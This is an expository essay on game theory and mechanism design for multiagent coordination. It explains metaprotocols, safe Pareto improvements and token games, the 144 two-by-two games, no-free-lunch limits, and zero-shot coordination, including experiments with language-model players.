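# General-purpose coordination protocols for multiagent problems

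## Coordination failures, protocols and metaprotocols

A coordination problem arises when an agent's best action depends on what other agents do. Drivers at a junction, firms picking a technical standard, states negotiating over arms, and programs bidding for time on a shared computer all face such problems. Often the agents end up with one outcome when another available outcome would have been better for all of them. People have responded with many kinds of rules, such as traffic lights, auctions, contracts and voting procedures, but nearly every one is designed for a single kind of situation. A metaprotocol is a procedure that agents could use to get better outcomes in many different coordination problems, including ones its designers never thought of. The limits of such a procedure are a question for game theory, mechanism design (the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested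 participants), complexity theory and, more recently, experiments with agents built on language models.

### Three games

In game theory, a game in its simplest form has a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function $u_i$ for each player $i$. An outcome is a combination of actions, one per player, and $u_i$ assigns a number to every outcome. The number measures how much the player wants the outcome, all things considered, so an altruist's payoffs already include the altruism. A strategy is a player's rule for choosing an action, and a mixed strategy chooses at random. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In symbols, an outcome $a$ is an equilibrium if $u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) \le u_i(a)$ for every player $i$ and every other action $a_i'$ available to that player, where $a_{-i}$ is the other players'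 actions in $a$.

Equilibria can be bad, and economists use the idea of a Pareto improvement to say so without weighing one player's gains against another's losses. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off. An outcome that allows no such change is Pareto optimal.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the famous case of a bad equilibrium. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give it these payoffs, with the row player's number first in each cell:

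| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 4 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way (it "strictly dominates" cooperating), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and both players get 1 when they could have had 3 by both cooperating. Misunderstanding isn't the cause, since a player who is certain that the other will cooperate still gains a point by defecting.

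Agents can fall into such a trap even when their interests largely align. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two AI agents that jointly provide a service, each choosing a quality from 0 to 7 for its own part. The service is only as good as its weaker part. Each agent's payoff is the lower of the two qualities, plus a bonus of 4 if it alone chose the lower number, or 2 if they tie. When both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, the other then does better by dropping to 5, and the undercutting continues until both choose 0 and get 2 each. Lengthening the quality scale can make the bonus arbitrarily small relative to the agents' shared interest, but both choosing 0 remains the only equilibrium.

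The Stag Hunt goes wrong differently. Rousseau told the story behind it in 1755, in a passage reprinted in *Evolutionary games on graphs*: hunters can catch a deer only if each stays at his post, and a hare runs past. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, put numbers on it:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **Hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

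Neither hunter in this game has any reason to exploit the other. A hunter who expects the partner to hunt stag wants to do the same, and both hunting stag is an equilibrium with the best outcome for both. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to stag alone loses 1.2. If a hunter thinks the partner will hunt stag with probability $p$, hunting stag has an expected payoff of $p - 1.2(1-p)$. This beats the certain 0 from hunting hare only if $p$ exceeds 6/11, or about 55%. A hunter who has no idea what the partner will do and puts the odds at even will therefore hunt hare.

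Game theorists call this pull toward safety "risk dominance". One equilibrium risk-dominates another if it has the higher Nash product, which is the product of what each player would lose by deviating alone. In the hunt above, the Nash product is 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 for hare. Stag is therefore the better equilibrium but also the riskier one, and fear that the partner will choose hare is enough to keep the players from reaching it. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) contains a worked example for a similar hunt.

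Chicken, the game of two drivers heading straight at each other, has no equilibrium that both players like best. The payoffs below come from Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, less one extra action that will matter later:

| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. In two equilibria, one driver dares and the other swerves. Neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, since one driver's gain is the other's loss. Every outcome except the crash is Pareto optimal, because the payoffs in each add up to 6, the highest total in the game. The drivers may still crash, because each may act on the equilibrium it prefers. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each dares with probability 1/6, so they crash one time in 36 and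 average about 2.67 each.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that if each driver expects to dare while the other swerves, neither will see a gain in the seemingly obvious settlement, a coin toss over who gets to dare. The toss would be worth 3 to each driver, but each expects 5, even though only one of them can get it. Asking the drivers what they expect may not help, because a driver who claims to expect a win has a better bargaining position than one who admits to doubts. The general problem of which of several equilibria the players will play is called equilibrium selection, and Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, consider it "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem."

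### What a protocol adds

Talk is the easiest remedy, and it suits the Stag Hunt. If one hunter says "stag" and the other believes it, the listener's best reply is stag, which makes stag the speaker's best choice too. A hunter who plans to hunt hare gains nothing by lying, since the payoff for hare is 0 whatever the partner does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player loses nothing by promising to cooperate but would lose a point by keeping the promise, so the listener has no reason to believe it. Dafoe and colleagues observe that in Chicken, one driver may announce a plan to drive straight and the other may pretend not to hear, believe or understand it.

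A protocol is a set of rules that fix which messages, commitments and moves agents may make, in what order, and with what consequences. A round of talk before play is a simple example. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (1996), compare a protocol to the rules for moving the pieces in chess, and a strategy to the way a player decides on the next move. Adding a protocol to a game makes a new game with more actions and different consequences, so its equilibria have to be worked out again. Bertino, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence & Cooperation*, describe mechanism design as "inverse game theory" because the designer starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules that make it an equilibrium.

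A sealed-bid auction shows how a few rules can resolve a conflict. Ann and Ben both want the same machine for an afternoon, and it is worth 10 to Ann and 7 to Ben. If both turn up and refuse to leave, they are playing something close to Chicken. The owner can instead impose a protocol in which each submits a bid without seeing the other's, the higher bidder wins, and the winner pays the owner the lower bid. Ann's bid decides whether she wins but not what she pays. If both bid their true values, Ann gets the machine for 7 and is 3 better off. Any other bid above 7 would give her the same result, and a bid below 7 would lose her the machine. Ben could win only by bidding more than 10, and would then pay 10 for something worth 7 to him. Neither can gain by misstating what the machine is worth, whatever the other bids. Economists call a protocol with this property incentive compatible, and here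 it means that the machine goes to the person who values it more without anybody having to know the values beforehand.

Whether the auction makes Ben better off depends on the default outcome, which is what would have happened without the protocol. If he would have arrived first and kept Ann out, the auction made him worse off.

The auction is a bespoke protocol, meaning one designed for a single kind of situation. It needs something to sell and money to pay with, so it doesn't help two stag hunters. The remedies for the three games are similarly specific. A public coin toss works in Chicken once the drivers have accepted it, because neither gains by disobeying it. The driver who has to swerve gets 1 and would get −9 by daring, while the other gets 5 and would get 3 by swerving. A coin toss doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting however the coin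 lands. The prisoners need a way to bind themselves to cooperate on condition that the other cooperates too. A binding contract is more general, since players could sign up to any outcome in any of the three games. In Chicken, though, they must first agree on which outcome to sign up to, which is what they disagreed about originally.

### Metaprotocols

Writing a separate set of rules for each game would take a long time. There are 144 distinct games with just two players and two actions each, even when games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the four outcomes. Dafoe and colleagues report that the players have some interest in common in the vast majority of these games, so poor coordination can leave both worse off. A metaprotocol is appealing because it can serve many kinds of problem. It takes a coordination problem as input and either changes how agents play it or selects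 a protocol for it.

A *transforming* metaprotocol converts the game it receives into another game that the agents play instead. Designing a good conversion is hard because raising payoffs can leave the agents worse off. In Chicken, for example, suppose a scheme raised the payoff for a crash from −9 to 0 for both drivers and left the other payoffs unchanged. Daring would become less dangerous, so in the mixed equilibrium each driver would dare with probability 2/3 instead of 1/6. They would crash in four games out of nine, and their average payoff would fall from 2.67 to 1.67.

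Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this by improving all the outcomes in proportion. In their example the column driver has one more action, Concede, which yields 8 to the row driver and 0 to the column driver whatever the row driver does. Nobody would concede in ordinary play, as swerving always pays the column driver more. But the drivers can agree beforehand to play a "token game": each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and the pair of words commits them to real actions and payments. If the row driver writes "dare" and the column driver "swerve", the column driver concedes and receives 3 from the other, which makes the payoffs 5 and 3 where they used to be 5 and 1. Similar commitments fill in the rest of the table, so that each payoff is half the old one plus 2.5:

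| | "Dare" | "Swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| **"Dare"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **"Swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

The temptations are in the same proportion as before, so in the mixed equilibrium the drivers still dare one time in six. Their average payoff is now about 3.83. The key assumption is that they play the new game the way they would have played the old one. If they do, neither can end up worse off, and nobody has to predict which equilibrium they would have chosen.

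A *selecting* metaprotocol leaves the game unchanged and gives the agents a procedure for settling on a protocol. They may choose one from an existing set, write a new one, or decide which agent takes which role in one. *Enabling Agents to Dynamically Select Protocols for Interactions* (2005) describes a scheme in which agents choose a protocol and assign its roles while the system is running, so the designer need not fix everything in advance.

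Computer scientists have mostly reserved the word "metaprotocol" for procedures of this kind, which select a protocol. *Pippi* (Christie, Chopra and Singh, 2022) defines metaprotocols as protocols whose parameters refer to the elements of another protocol, and uses them to let agents propose a protocol and recruit others to its roles. *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses "meta-protocol" to mean a protocol for negotiating communication protocols, in which agents agree in natural language and then generate the code to match. It cites *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024), which had already called its system, Agora, a meta protocol. A more recent survey, *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), still uses the term for Agora.

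Agreeing on a message format is useful but solves only a small part of the problem. *Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025) lists the Agent Network Protocol and Agora among systems that deliver and secure messages but "stop short of coordination." This seems right, since two drivers could share a flawless message format and still crash. The wider sense of "metaprotocol" used here, which also includes the transforming kind, is a working definition. The word has no settled meaning, and some schemes that fit the definition, such as token games, have other names in the literature.

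### Three demands

A useful metaprotocol must be general, meaning that it works across a wide problem class (the set of games it is for) without being redesigned for each game. It must add value, so that agents do better with it than they would by default. It must also be computable, meaning that agents can work out what it requires and do it with the time and communication they have.

A protocol can easily meet two of these requirements by giving up the third. "Carry on as you were" is perfectly general and takes no computation, but it doesn't improve outcomes. A traffic light takes little computation and saves lives, but it only works at junctions. "Search every possible set of rules and adopt the best one for this game" would be general and valuable, but nobody could finish the search.

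Protocols that must guarantee a stronger kind of improvement work in fewer games. The token game above is a safe Pareto improvement, a joint commitment that leaves no player worse off however they would have played the original game, given the assumption about similar games. Without the Concede action, no token game can offer such an improvement in Chicken, even with payments between the drivers. The three outcomes without a crash already give the drivers all 6 points available, so neither driver can do better in them without the other doing worse. Only the crash can be improved, and improving it alone changes the drivers' incentives. Sauerberg and Oesterheld make safe Pareto improvements possible in nearly every game by having an outsider buy a security tied to the result, but the protocol then depends on finding such an outsider. A weaker standard, which requires only that some good equilibrium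 exists, covers many more games but leaves the players in conflict over which equilibrium to play.

Computation gets harder as a protocol becomes more general because the input grows. Thirty agents with two actions each have more than a billion possible outcomes, and a protocol that accepts an arbitrary game among them would need every agent's payoff for each outcome. Marro and colleagues describe a similar three-way conflict in communication. They want message formats that can express anything, run efficiently and are easy to support, and they argue that no single format is best at all three.

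The tension between value and computation is clearest in mechanism design. In *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2002), Conitzer and Sandholm compare general mechanisms with ones designed for a particular case. The Vickrey–Groves–Clarke mechanism, which extends Ann and Ben's auction to many other group decisions, needs no information about what the agents want, but it works only if they can make payments and each values money independently of everything else. Without such restrictions, general mechanisms are subject to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which any scheme for combining preferences over at least three possible outcomes either makes one agent a dictator or, for some preferences, lets an agent gain by lying. A mechanism designed for a particular case can avoid this limitation because it need not work for preferences that never occur there, and it may also give better outcomes.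 However, someone must solve the design problem anew for each case. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that when payments are not available and the mechanism must be deterministic, this problem is NP-complete even with two agents, which means that no known method solves every instance in reasonable time. If the mechanism may choose its outcome by lottery, the problem reduces to linear programming, which computers solve efficiently, and the result is never worse than the best deterministic mechanism by the designer's own measure.

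## What it means for a protocol to be general

Dafoe and colleagues contrast a narrow cooperative intelligence, which solves a limited class of problems and fails when conditions change, with a general one that can handle anything from personal disputes to arms control. This contrast describes the ambition behind metaprotocols, but it doesn't specify what a designer would have to show to establish that a protocol is general. Calling a protocol general could mean any of four claims, and a protocol can satisfy one but fail another.

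### Four claims

Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the problem class and $\pi$ the protocol. For a game $g$, let $d_i(g)$ be agent $i$'s payoff in the default outcome and $v_i(g,\pi)$ its payoff with the protocol, after subtracting any overhead from running it.

The weakest claim is *coverage*, which means that agents can run the protocol on every game in the class:

$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq \mathrm{dom}(\pi)$$

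Here $\mathrm{dom}(\pi)$ is the set of games for which the rules specify what the agents do and the procedure eventually ends. Coverage doesn't imply that the agents gain anything.

*Uniform benefit* means that the protocol makes a Pareto improvement in every game:

$$\text{for every } g \in \mathcal{G}:\quad v_i(g,\pi) \ge d_i(g) \text{ for all } i, \text{ and } v_j(g,\pi) > d_j(g) \text{ for some } j$$

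This condition is too strong if taken literally. If the class contains even one game whose default outcome is already Pareto optimal, no protocol can satisfy the condition without bringing in outside resources. A more reasonable version requires that the protocol never hurts anybody and helps somebody whenever possible.

*Typical benefit* needs a probability distribution $D$ over the class as well as the class itself:

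$$\Pr_{g \sim D}\left[\pi \text{ makes a Pareto improvement in } g\right] \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the share of failures the designer will tolerate. Figures for how often safe Pareto improvements exist in randomly generated games are claims of this type. Some designers would rather know the average gain, $\mathbb{E}_{g \sim D}[v_i(g,\pi) - d_i(g)]$, which can be negative even when failures are rare. For example, if a protocol raises every agent's payoff by 0.1 in 95 games out of 100 and lowers it by 5 in the other five, each agent loses about 0.16 per game on average.

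The remaining claim, *partner generality*, is about company rather than games: the protocol still works when the other agents are strangers.

A round of announcements has coverage on any game whose players share a language, but it lacks uniform benefit because it changes nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Bruns and Kimmich (2021), in *Archetypal games generate diverse models of power, conflict, and cooperation*, warn that punitive sanctions may solve some dilemmas but be counterproductive in coordination problems. For example, a rule could fine any robot for standing idle. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where idleness is the selfish move, a large enough fine gets both robots working. But when two robots need the same doorway, one has to wait, and the fine makes both enter at once. If nine in ten problems are of the first kind, the rule has typical benefit with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ but does real damage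 in the other tenth.

### The 144 games

All of these claims except partner generality refer to a class of games, and the choice of class can settle the answer before anyone examines the protocol. The smallest class worth studying is the set of 144 two-player, two-action games, which David Robinson and David Goforth mapped in 2005. The count comes from the 24 ways each player can rank the four outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) without ties. That makes 576 pairs of rankings, and relabelling the rows or the columns doesn't alter the situation, which leaves 576/4 = 144. (Treating the two players as interchangeable reduces the number again, to 78.)

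Robinson and Goforth arranged these games in a "periodic table" in which neighbours differ by one swap in one player's ranking. *From Tragedy to Win-win* (Bruns, 2018) uses the table to trace how one game turns into another. If both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma swap their best and second-best outcomes, the game becomes a Stag Hunt. If they swap their two worst outcomes instead, it becomes Chicken. A protocol that gets one such swap wrong for each player may therefore apply the remedy for the wrong game.

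Many games in the table are unlike the famous dilemmas. In 36 of them, a quarter of the table, both players get their best result in the same outcome. Nine of those are stag hunts, and by Bruns's account several of the nine are easy because the cautious move also leads to the best outcome. In the other 27, at least one player has an action that is better whatever the other does, and the other player's best reply then gives both their favourite outcome. A protocol can't improve the outcome in these 27 games, and one that takes any time or resources makes the players worse off.

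The Prisoner's Dilemma and its four asymmetric relatives are only five of the games in the table. Another eighteen are cyclic, which means that at every outcome one player would rather switch actions. Announcements fail in these games for a different reason. If the listener plays the best reply to the announced action, the speaker then wants to switch, so the listener shouldn't believe the announcement.

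Identifying the right game among the 144 might not be enough for a protocol to select a good solution. Bruns reports that Robinson and Goforth found their map did not yield a unified set of solutions, partly because rankings leave out the size of the payoffs. For example, raising the payoff for defecting alone from 4 to 7 in the Prisoner's Dilemma introduced earlier does not change the rankings. But players who meet repeatedly can now average 3.5 by taking turns defecting, so a protocol that enforces steady cooperation, which gives them 3, is no longer the better one.

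### Announcements or contracts

A small calculation shows how much depends on the mix of problems. A free round of announcements takes two stag hunters from 0 to 1 each and leaves two prisoners where they were. A binding contract also gains each hunter 1, and it gains each prisoner 2 by taking them from 1 to 3, but suppose it costs each agent 0.3 to run. If a share $p$ of problems are Stag Hunts and the rest are Prisoner's Dilemmas, the average gains per agent are:

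$$\text{announcement: } p \qquad\qquad \text{contract: } p + 2(1-p) - 0.3 = 1.7 - p$$

The announcement round does better only if $p > 1.7 - p$, which means more than 85% of problems must be Stag Hunts. Both protocols have full coverage of this class, so coverage doesn't help us choose between them.

Agents that can tell which game they are in do better still, because they can announce in the hunts and sign contracts in the dilemmas. Their average payoff is $1.7 - 0.7p$. Their advantage over the better of the two fixed protocols peaks at about 0.26, when $p = 0.85$. A selecting metaprotocol is therefore not worth using in this class if running it lowers the average payoff by more than that, even if it always selects correctly.

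Including other games changes the result again. We can crudely assume that neither protocol gains anything outside the hunts and dilemmas, while the contract still lowers payoffs by 0.3 in every game. The contract then does better only if dilemmas make up more than 15% of all problems, but they make up about 3.5% of the table of 144 games.

Climate diplomacy offers a class that somebody chose for a practical reason. DeCanio and Fremstad (2013), in *Game theory and climate diplomacy*, picked out 25 of the 144 games as potentially relevant to negotiations between two powers. They kept the games in which both sides prefer joint abatement to joint pollution and in which each side's pollution harms the other. Eight of the 25 contain no conflict at all, and three are the Prisoner's Dilemma and two close relatives. With every game in a class equally likely, and the gains assumed above, the averages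 are:

| Problem class | Stag hunts | Dilemmas | Announcement | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunts and dilemmas only | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 0.64 | 1.06 |
| Climate games | 1 of 25 | 3 of 25 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| All two-by-two games | 9 of 144 | 5 of 144 | 0.06 | −0.17 |

The figures understate the usefulness of contracts, which can also help in games such as Chicken. Still, the better protocol varies from row to row even though the protocols themselves stay the same.

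The most relevant row depends on which games agents actually play. If every payoff is an independent random draw, all 144 games are equally likely, and the strict Prisoner's Dilemma comes up once in 144 games on average. Bruns suggests on this basis that social dilemmas may be rarer than the literature implies, but grants that their frequency in practice is an empirical question. For protocol designers, the inference looks weak even as a default assumption. Agents look for a protocol when things are going badly, so they will seldom use one in the 27 harmonious games and will often use one in dilemmas. But a protocol that agents run automatically on every interaction would be used in harmonious games constantly, and would add overhead each time.

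Experimenters face the same choice of weights. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round games from the families in this taxonomy. Their set included 324 win-win games and 63 from the Prisoner's Dilemma family, so an overall average would have given the easy win-win games about five times the weight of the Prisoner's Dilemma games. They scored the families separately and found that the models did well in both but poorly in games where the players had to coordinate on an option that one of them liked less.

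### The no-free-lunch argument

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that whatever an optimisation algorithm gains on one class of problems it loses on another, which seems to make general methods impossible in principle. Suppose each of two boxes may or may not contain a coin, which gives four possible arrangements. Whichever box a searcher opens first, it contains a coin in two of the four. If the arrangements are equally likely, neither order of search is better than the other.

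Carried over to coordination, the argument runs as follows:

1. A metaprotocol searches for a good outcome, and learns about a game only by trying outcomes and seeing what they pay.
2. Its performance depends only on the payoffs it finds along the way.
3. All the problems in the class are equally likely, and the class contains every rearrangement of each problem's payoffs among its outcomes.
4. Under these conditions, all procedures that never try the same outcome twice perform equally well on average.
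5. So no metaprotocol does better on average than trying outcomes at random.

Step 4 is a sharpened form of the theorem, which Igel and Toussaint set out in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. They explain that, for equally likely problems, the result holds if and only if the class is closed under permutation, which is the rearrangement condition in step 3. They also prove a version for unequal probabilities, in which only problems that are rearrangements of one another have to be equally likely.

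The condition in step 3 holds for random payoff tables, because shuffling the four cells of a random two-by-two game produces another game that was just as likely to come up. It fails for classes of coordination problems chosen for a purpose. For example, swapping the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma produces Deadlock, a game in which both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation and so face no dilemma. The 25 climate games include the Prisoner's Dilemma but not Deadlock, so that class isn't closed under permutation. Swapping the mutual-cooperation cell of a Prisoner's Dilemma with a cell where only one player defects produces a cyclic game.

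Larger games tend to have structure that a shuffle would destroy. Igel and Toussaint show that a class of problems can't be closed under permutation if there is a limit on how sharply values change between neighbouring options in its members. The game in which two agents choose a service quality from 0 to 7 has such a limit. A one-step change in either quality shifts a payoff by at most 3 points, while payoffs range from 0 to 10. Closed classes are also a very small share of all possible classes. With four options that are each good or bad, there are 16 possible problems, which can be grouped into 65,535 non-empty classes. By Igel and Toussaint's formula, 31 of those are closed.

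Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that he never meant the uniform distribution as a description of the world, and that its falsity does not by itself justify any particular method. If one algorithm beats another on some distributions of problems, it loses by a corresponding amount on the others. An algorithm is good only if it fits the distribution it actually faces, so a designer who recommends one still has to say something about that distribution. Assuming that simpler problems are more likely helps only a little. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) shows that some algorithms do outperform others under this assumption, but that under weak conditions no computable algorithm does much better than random search.

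The analogy is weakest at step 1. A searcher fails because it doesn't know where the good options are, whereas players in a Prisoner's Dilemma fail because of their incentives. A contract raises their payoffs by changing those incentives, which requires no discovery. The theorem doesn't imply that this gain must be offset by a loss in another game, and if signing is optional and free, agents in other games can ignore the contract. The theorem applies more strongly to a metaprotocol that must find good rules for an unfamiliar game by trial and error, since that is search. Even then, it only rules out being superior across all possible problems, which a protocol doesn't need to be useful.

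### Unfamiliar partners

A protocol can suit every game in its class and still fail with some players. In zero-shot coordination, agents must coordinate with partners they have never met. Agents trained separately may have learned good but incompatible ways to play. Cooperative AI (2021), a workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, included this problem among its themes.

*Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 2013) analyses a game that isolates the difficulty. Two agents each move left or right, and both get 1 if they end up in the same place and 0 otherwise. They have identical interests and know the whole game, but it gives them no reason to prefer either side. Boutilier sorts the remedies into communication, convention and learning. In the simplest learning scheme, each agent counts the other's past moves and plays the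 best reply. The agents begin by choosing at random, and half the time they match immediately and stay matched. If they miss, each expects the other to repeat its move, so both switch sides and miss again. The counts are then equal, so they choose at random again. Their chance of having matched is 50% at the first meeting, 75% by the third and 87.5% by the fifth.

A zero-shot test allows no such warm-up. Suppose many pairs learn this game separately, and half settle on left and half on right. Every agent scores 1 with its training partner but averages 0.5 with a partner from another pair, the same as choosing at random. Testing agents only with their training partners would not reveal this failure.

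Preparing for strangers can also mean doing worse with familiar partners. Suppose there is a third meeting place in the middle, worth 0.8 to each agent if both go there. Agents that train together will ignore it, because they can get 1 elsewhere. But strangers who can't tell the two sides apart (they may be facing each other, so that one's left is the other's right) can expect 0.5 if they each pick a side and 0.8 if they both go to the middle. The middle is what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, an option that stands out enough for each agent to expect the other to choose it. An agent that always goes there has partner generality, but it gets 0.2 less than it could whenever it meets a partner it trained with.

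GPT-4 had trouble with an easier version of the problem. Akata and colleagues gave it a game in which two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. Its partner alternated between the two options, as people often do in this game. GPT-4 could see the history of play and was able to predict its partner's moves, but over ten rounds it didn't adopt the pattern. It coordinated better when the experimenters asked it to predict the next move before choosing its own. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its scores are a poor guide to current agents. The more useful finding is that it had the information about its partner but didn't act on it until prompted.

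An agent that follows a metaprotocol may meet strangers that also follow it and strangers that have never heard of it. A rule such as "the agent with the lower serial number announces a side, and the other follows" solves the left-or-right game for any two agents that have adopted it, but it doesn't help an agent whose partner doesn't know the rule. A designer who claims partner generality should say which kind of stranger the protocol can handle, and what happens to an agent that follows the protocol when its partner doesn't.

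## What it means for a protocol to add value

A protocol is worth running only if agents do better with it than they would have done without it. The value it adds for agent $i$ in game $g$ is the payoff under the protocol, net of running costs, minus the default payoff:

$$\Delta_i = v_i(g,\pi) - d_i(g)$$

In the prisoner's dilemma, a contract that raises a prisoner's payoff from 1 to 3 adds 1.7 if running it takes 0.3 from that payoff. The baseline of 1 is clear because each prisoner does better by defecting whatever the other does. In most games, it is harder to establish what agents would get without the protocol. A designer also has to combine the changes in several agents' payoffs into one judgment of the protocol's value, and the choice of standard can reverse that judgment.

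By the loosest standard, a protocol adds value if it raises total welfare, meaning that the $\Delta_i$ add up to more than zero. The auction between Ann and Ben meets this standard even if Ben would otherwise have arrived first and kept the machine. Without the auction, Ben would have had the machine, worth 7 to him, and Ann and the owner would have had nothing. With the auction, Ann gains 3, the owner gains 7 and Ben loses 7, so the total rises from 7 to 10. An owner who can impose rules may accept Ben's loss, but a metaprotocol that needs its users' consent can't rely on this standard, because Ben would refuse.

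A Pareto improvement in expectation deals with Ben's objection. Every agent must expect to do at least as well with the protocol as without it, and somebody must expect to do better:

$$\mathbb{E}_i[\Delta_i] \ge 0 \text{ for every } i, \text{ with strict inequality for somebody}$$

Each expectation $\mathbb{E}_i$ uses agent $i$'s own beliefs. This makes consent possible, but it also lets in protocols that create nothing. Two people who disagree about tomorrow's weather can both expect to gain from a bet on it, even though the bet only moves money from one to the other.

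The strictest of the three standards is the safe Pareto improvement (SPI), which Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), introduced. They write $\Pi(G)$ for the outcome that would result if the players played game $G$, whatever that outcome might be. A new game $G'$ is an SPI on $G$ if

$$u_i(\Pi(G')) \ge u_i(\Pi(G)) \text{ for every player } i, \text{ with certainty}$$

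The certainty depends on stated assumptions about $\Pi$, for example that nobody plays a strictly dominated action. But the condition contains no probabilities, so agents can check it without agreeing on what would have happened by default.

### Disputed defaults

In Chicken, two drivers who both expect to win will turn down the coin toss, which is worth 3 points to each, even if neither is certain of winning. With 5 points for a win and −9 for a crash, a driver who plans to dare and is 95% sure that the other will swerve expects 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 9 = 4.3 points. If both think this way, they expect 8.6 points in total, but no outcome of the game is worth more than 6 in total, so every possible settlement gives at least one driver less than that driver expects from refusing. If both refuse and dare as planned, they crash.

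Drivers with doubts also have a reason to exaggerate their confidence. A driver who privately thinks the chance is 50% would gain from the coin toss, but can hold out for 4.3 by claiming to be 95% sure.

Some agents have no estimate of a protocol's value to exaggerate. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider players who delegate a game to representatives because they trust the representatives' judgement more than their own. These players can't easily work out what delegation is worth to them, because they would have to analyse the game they delegated. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, which means people can't attach probabilities to the possible outcomes.

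Researchers often avoid the problem by assuming that the players reach one particular equilibrium. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives several examples, including measures of a mediator's value that assume either the best or the worst equilibrium. In Chicken, whether the coin toss adds value depends on which equilibrium is assumed. The toss gives the drivers a total of 6, the same as either equilibrium in which one driver swerves, so it adds nothing relative to those. It adds 0.67 relative to the mixed equilibrium, where the total averages 5.33.

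### Making an improvement safe

An SPI avoids the dispute by improving on every outcome that might have been the default. The token game introduced earlier does this for a version of Chicken in which the column driver can also concede:

| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

The construction starts by deleting strictly dominated actions, which here means only Concede. The game that remains after all such deletions is the reduced game, which here is ordinary Chicken. Concede is still physically possible, though, and it produces 8 points, the highest total in the table.

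Next, the drivers need a game that is isomorphic to the reduced one. Two games are isomorphic if their actions match up one to one and each player's payoffs convert by a formula $u_i' = m_i u_i + b_i$, with $m_i > 0$, the same kind of formula that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Here the formula is $0.5v + 2.5$ for both drivers. It halves both a driver's gain from daring when the other swerves (from 2 points to 1) and its loss from daring when the other dares (from 10 to 5), so any belief about the other driver that justified daring before still justifies it.

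Sauerberg and Oesterheld then assume that players play isomorphic games in corresponding ways, so that a driver who would have dared writes "dare". The drivers' commitments produce the required payoffs as follows:

| Row writes, column writes | Payoffs needed | What the drivers do | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dare", "swerve" | 5, 3 | Row dares, column concedes (8, 0) | Row pays 3 |
| "swerve", "dare" | 3, 5 | Row dares, column concedes (8, 0) | Row pays 5 |
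| "swerve", "swerve" | 4, 4 | Row dares, column concedes (8, 0) | Row pays 4 |
| "dare", "dare" | −2, −2 | Lottery: 5/12 chance that both dare, 7/12 that both swerve | None |

In the last row, each driver's average payoff is $\frac{5}{12}(-9) + \frac{7}{12}(3) = -2$. The drivers reveal their words at the same moment, using paper or a cryptographic equivalent, and a public source of randomness can decide the lottery. Anyone watching can then check whether the drivers kept their promises, so a driver who didn't could face punishment by a court or a damaged reputation.

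The real risk of crashing gives the drivers a reason not to always write "dare". Suppose they replaced the last row with a harmless, even split of the 8 points. A driver who writes "dare" would then get 4 points rather than the 3 from writing "swerve" if the other driver writes "dare", and 5 rather than 4 if the other writes "swerve". Both would always write "dare", and the protocol would amount to an agreement to take 4 points each. Drivers who each expect 4.3 would turn that down. The token game keeps the danger of daring in proportion to its rewards, so the drivers don't have to settle who would have won.

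The table below shows how much each protocol adds for the two drivers, depending on what the default would have been:

| Default outcome | Even split of 8 | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Row dares, column swerves (5, 1) | −1, +3 | 0, +2 |
| Row swerves, column dares (1, 5) | +3, −1 | +2, 0 |
| Both swerve (3, 3) | +1, +1 | +1, +1 |
| Both dare (−9, −9) | +13, +13 | +7, +7 |

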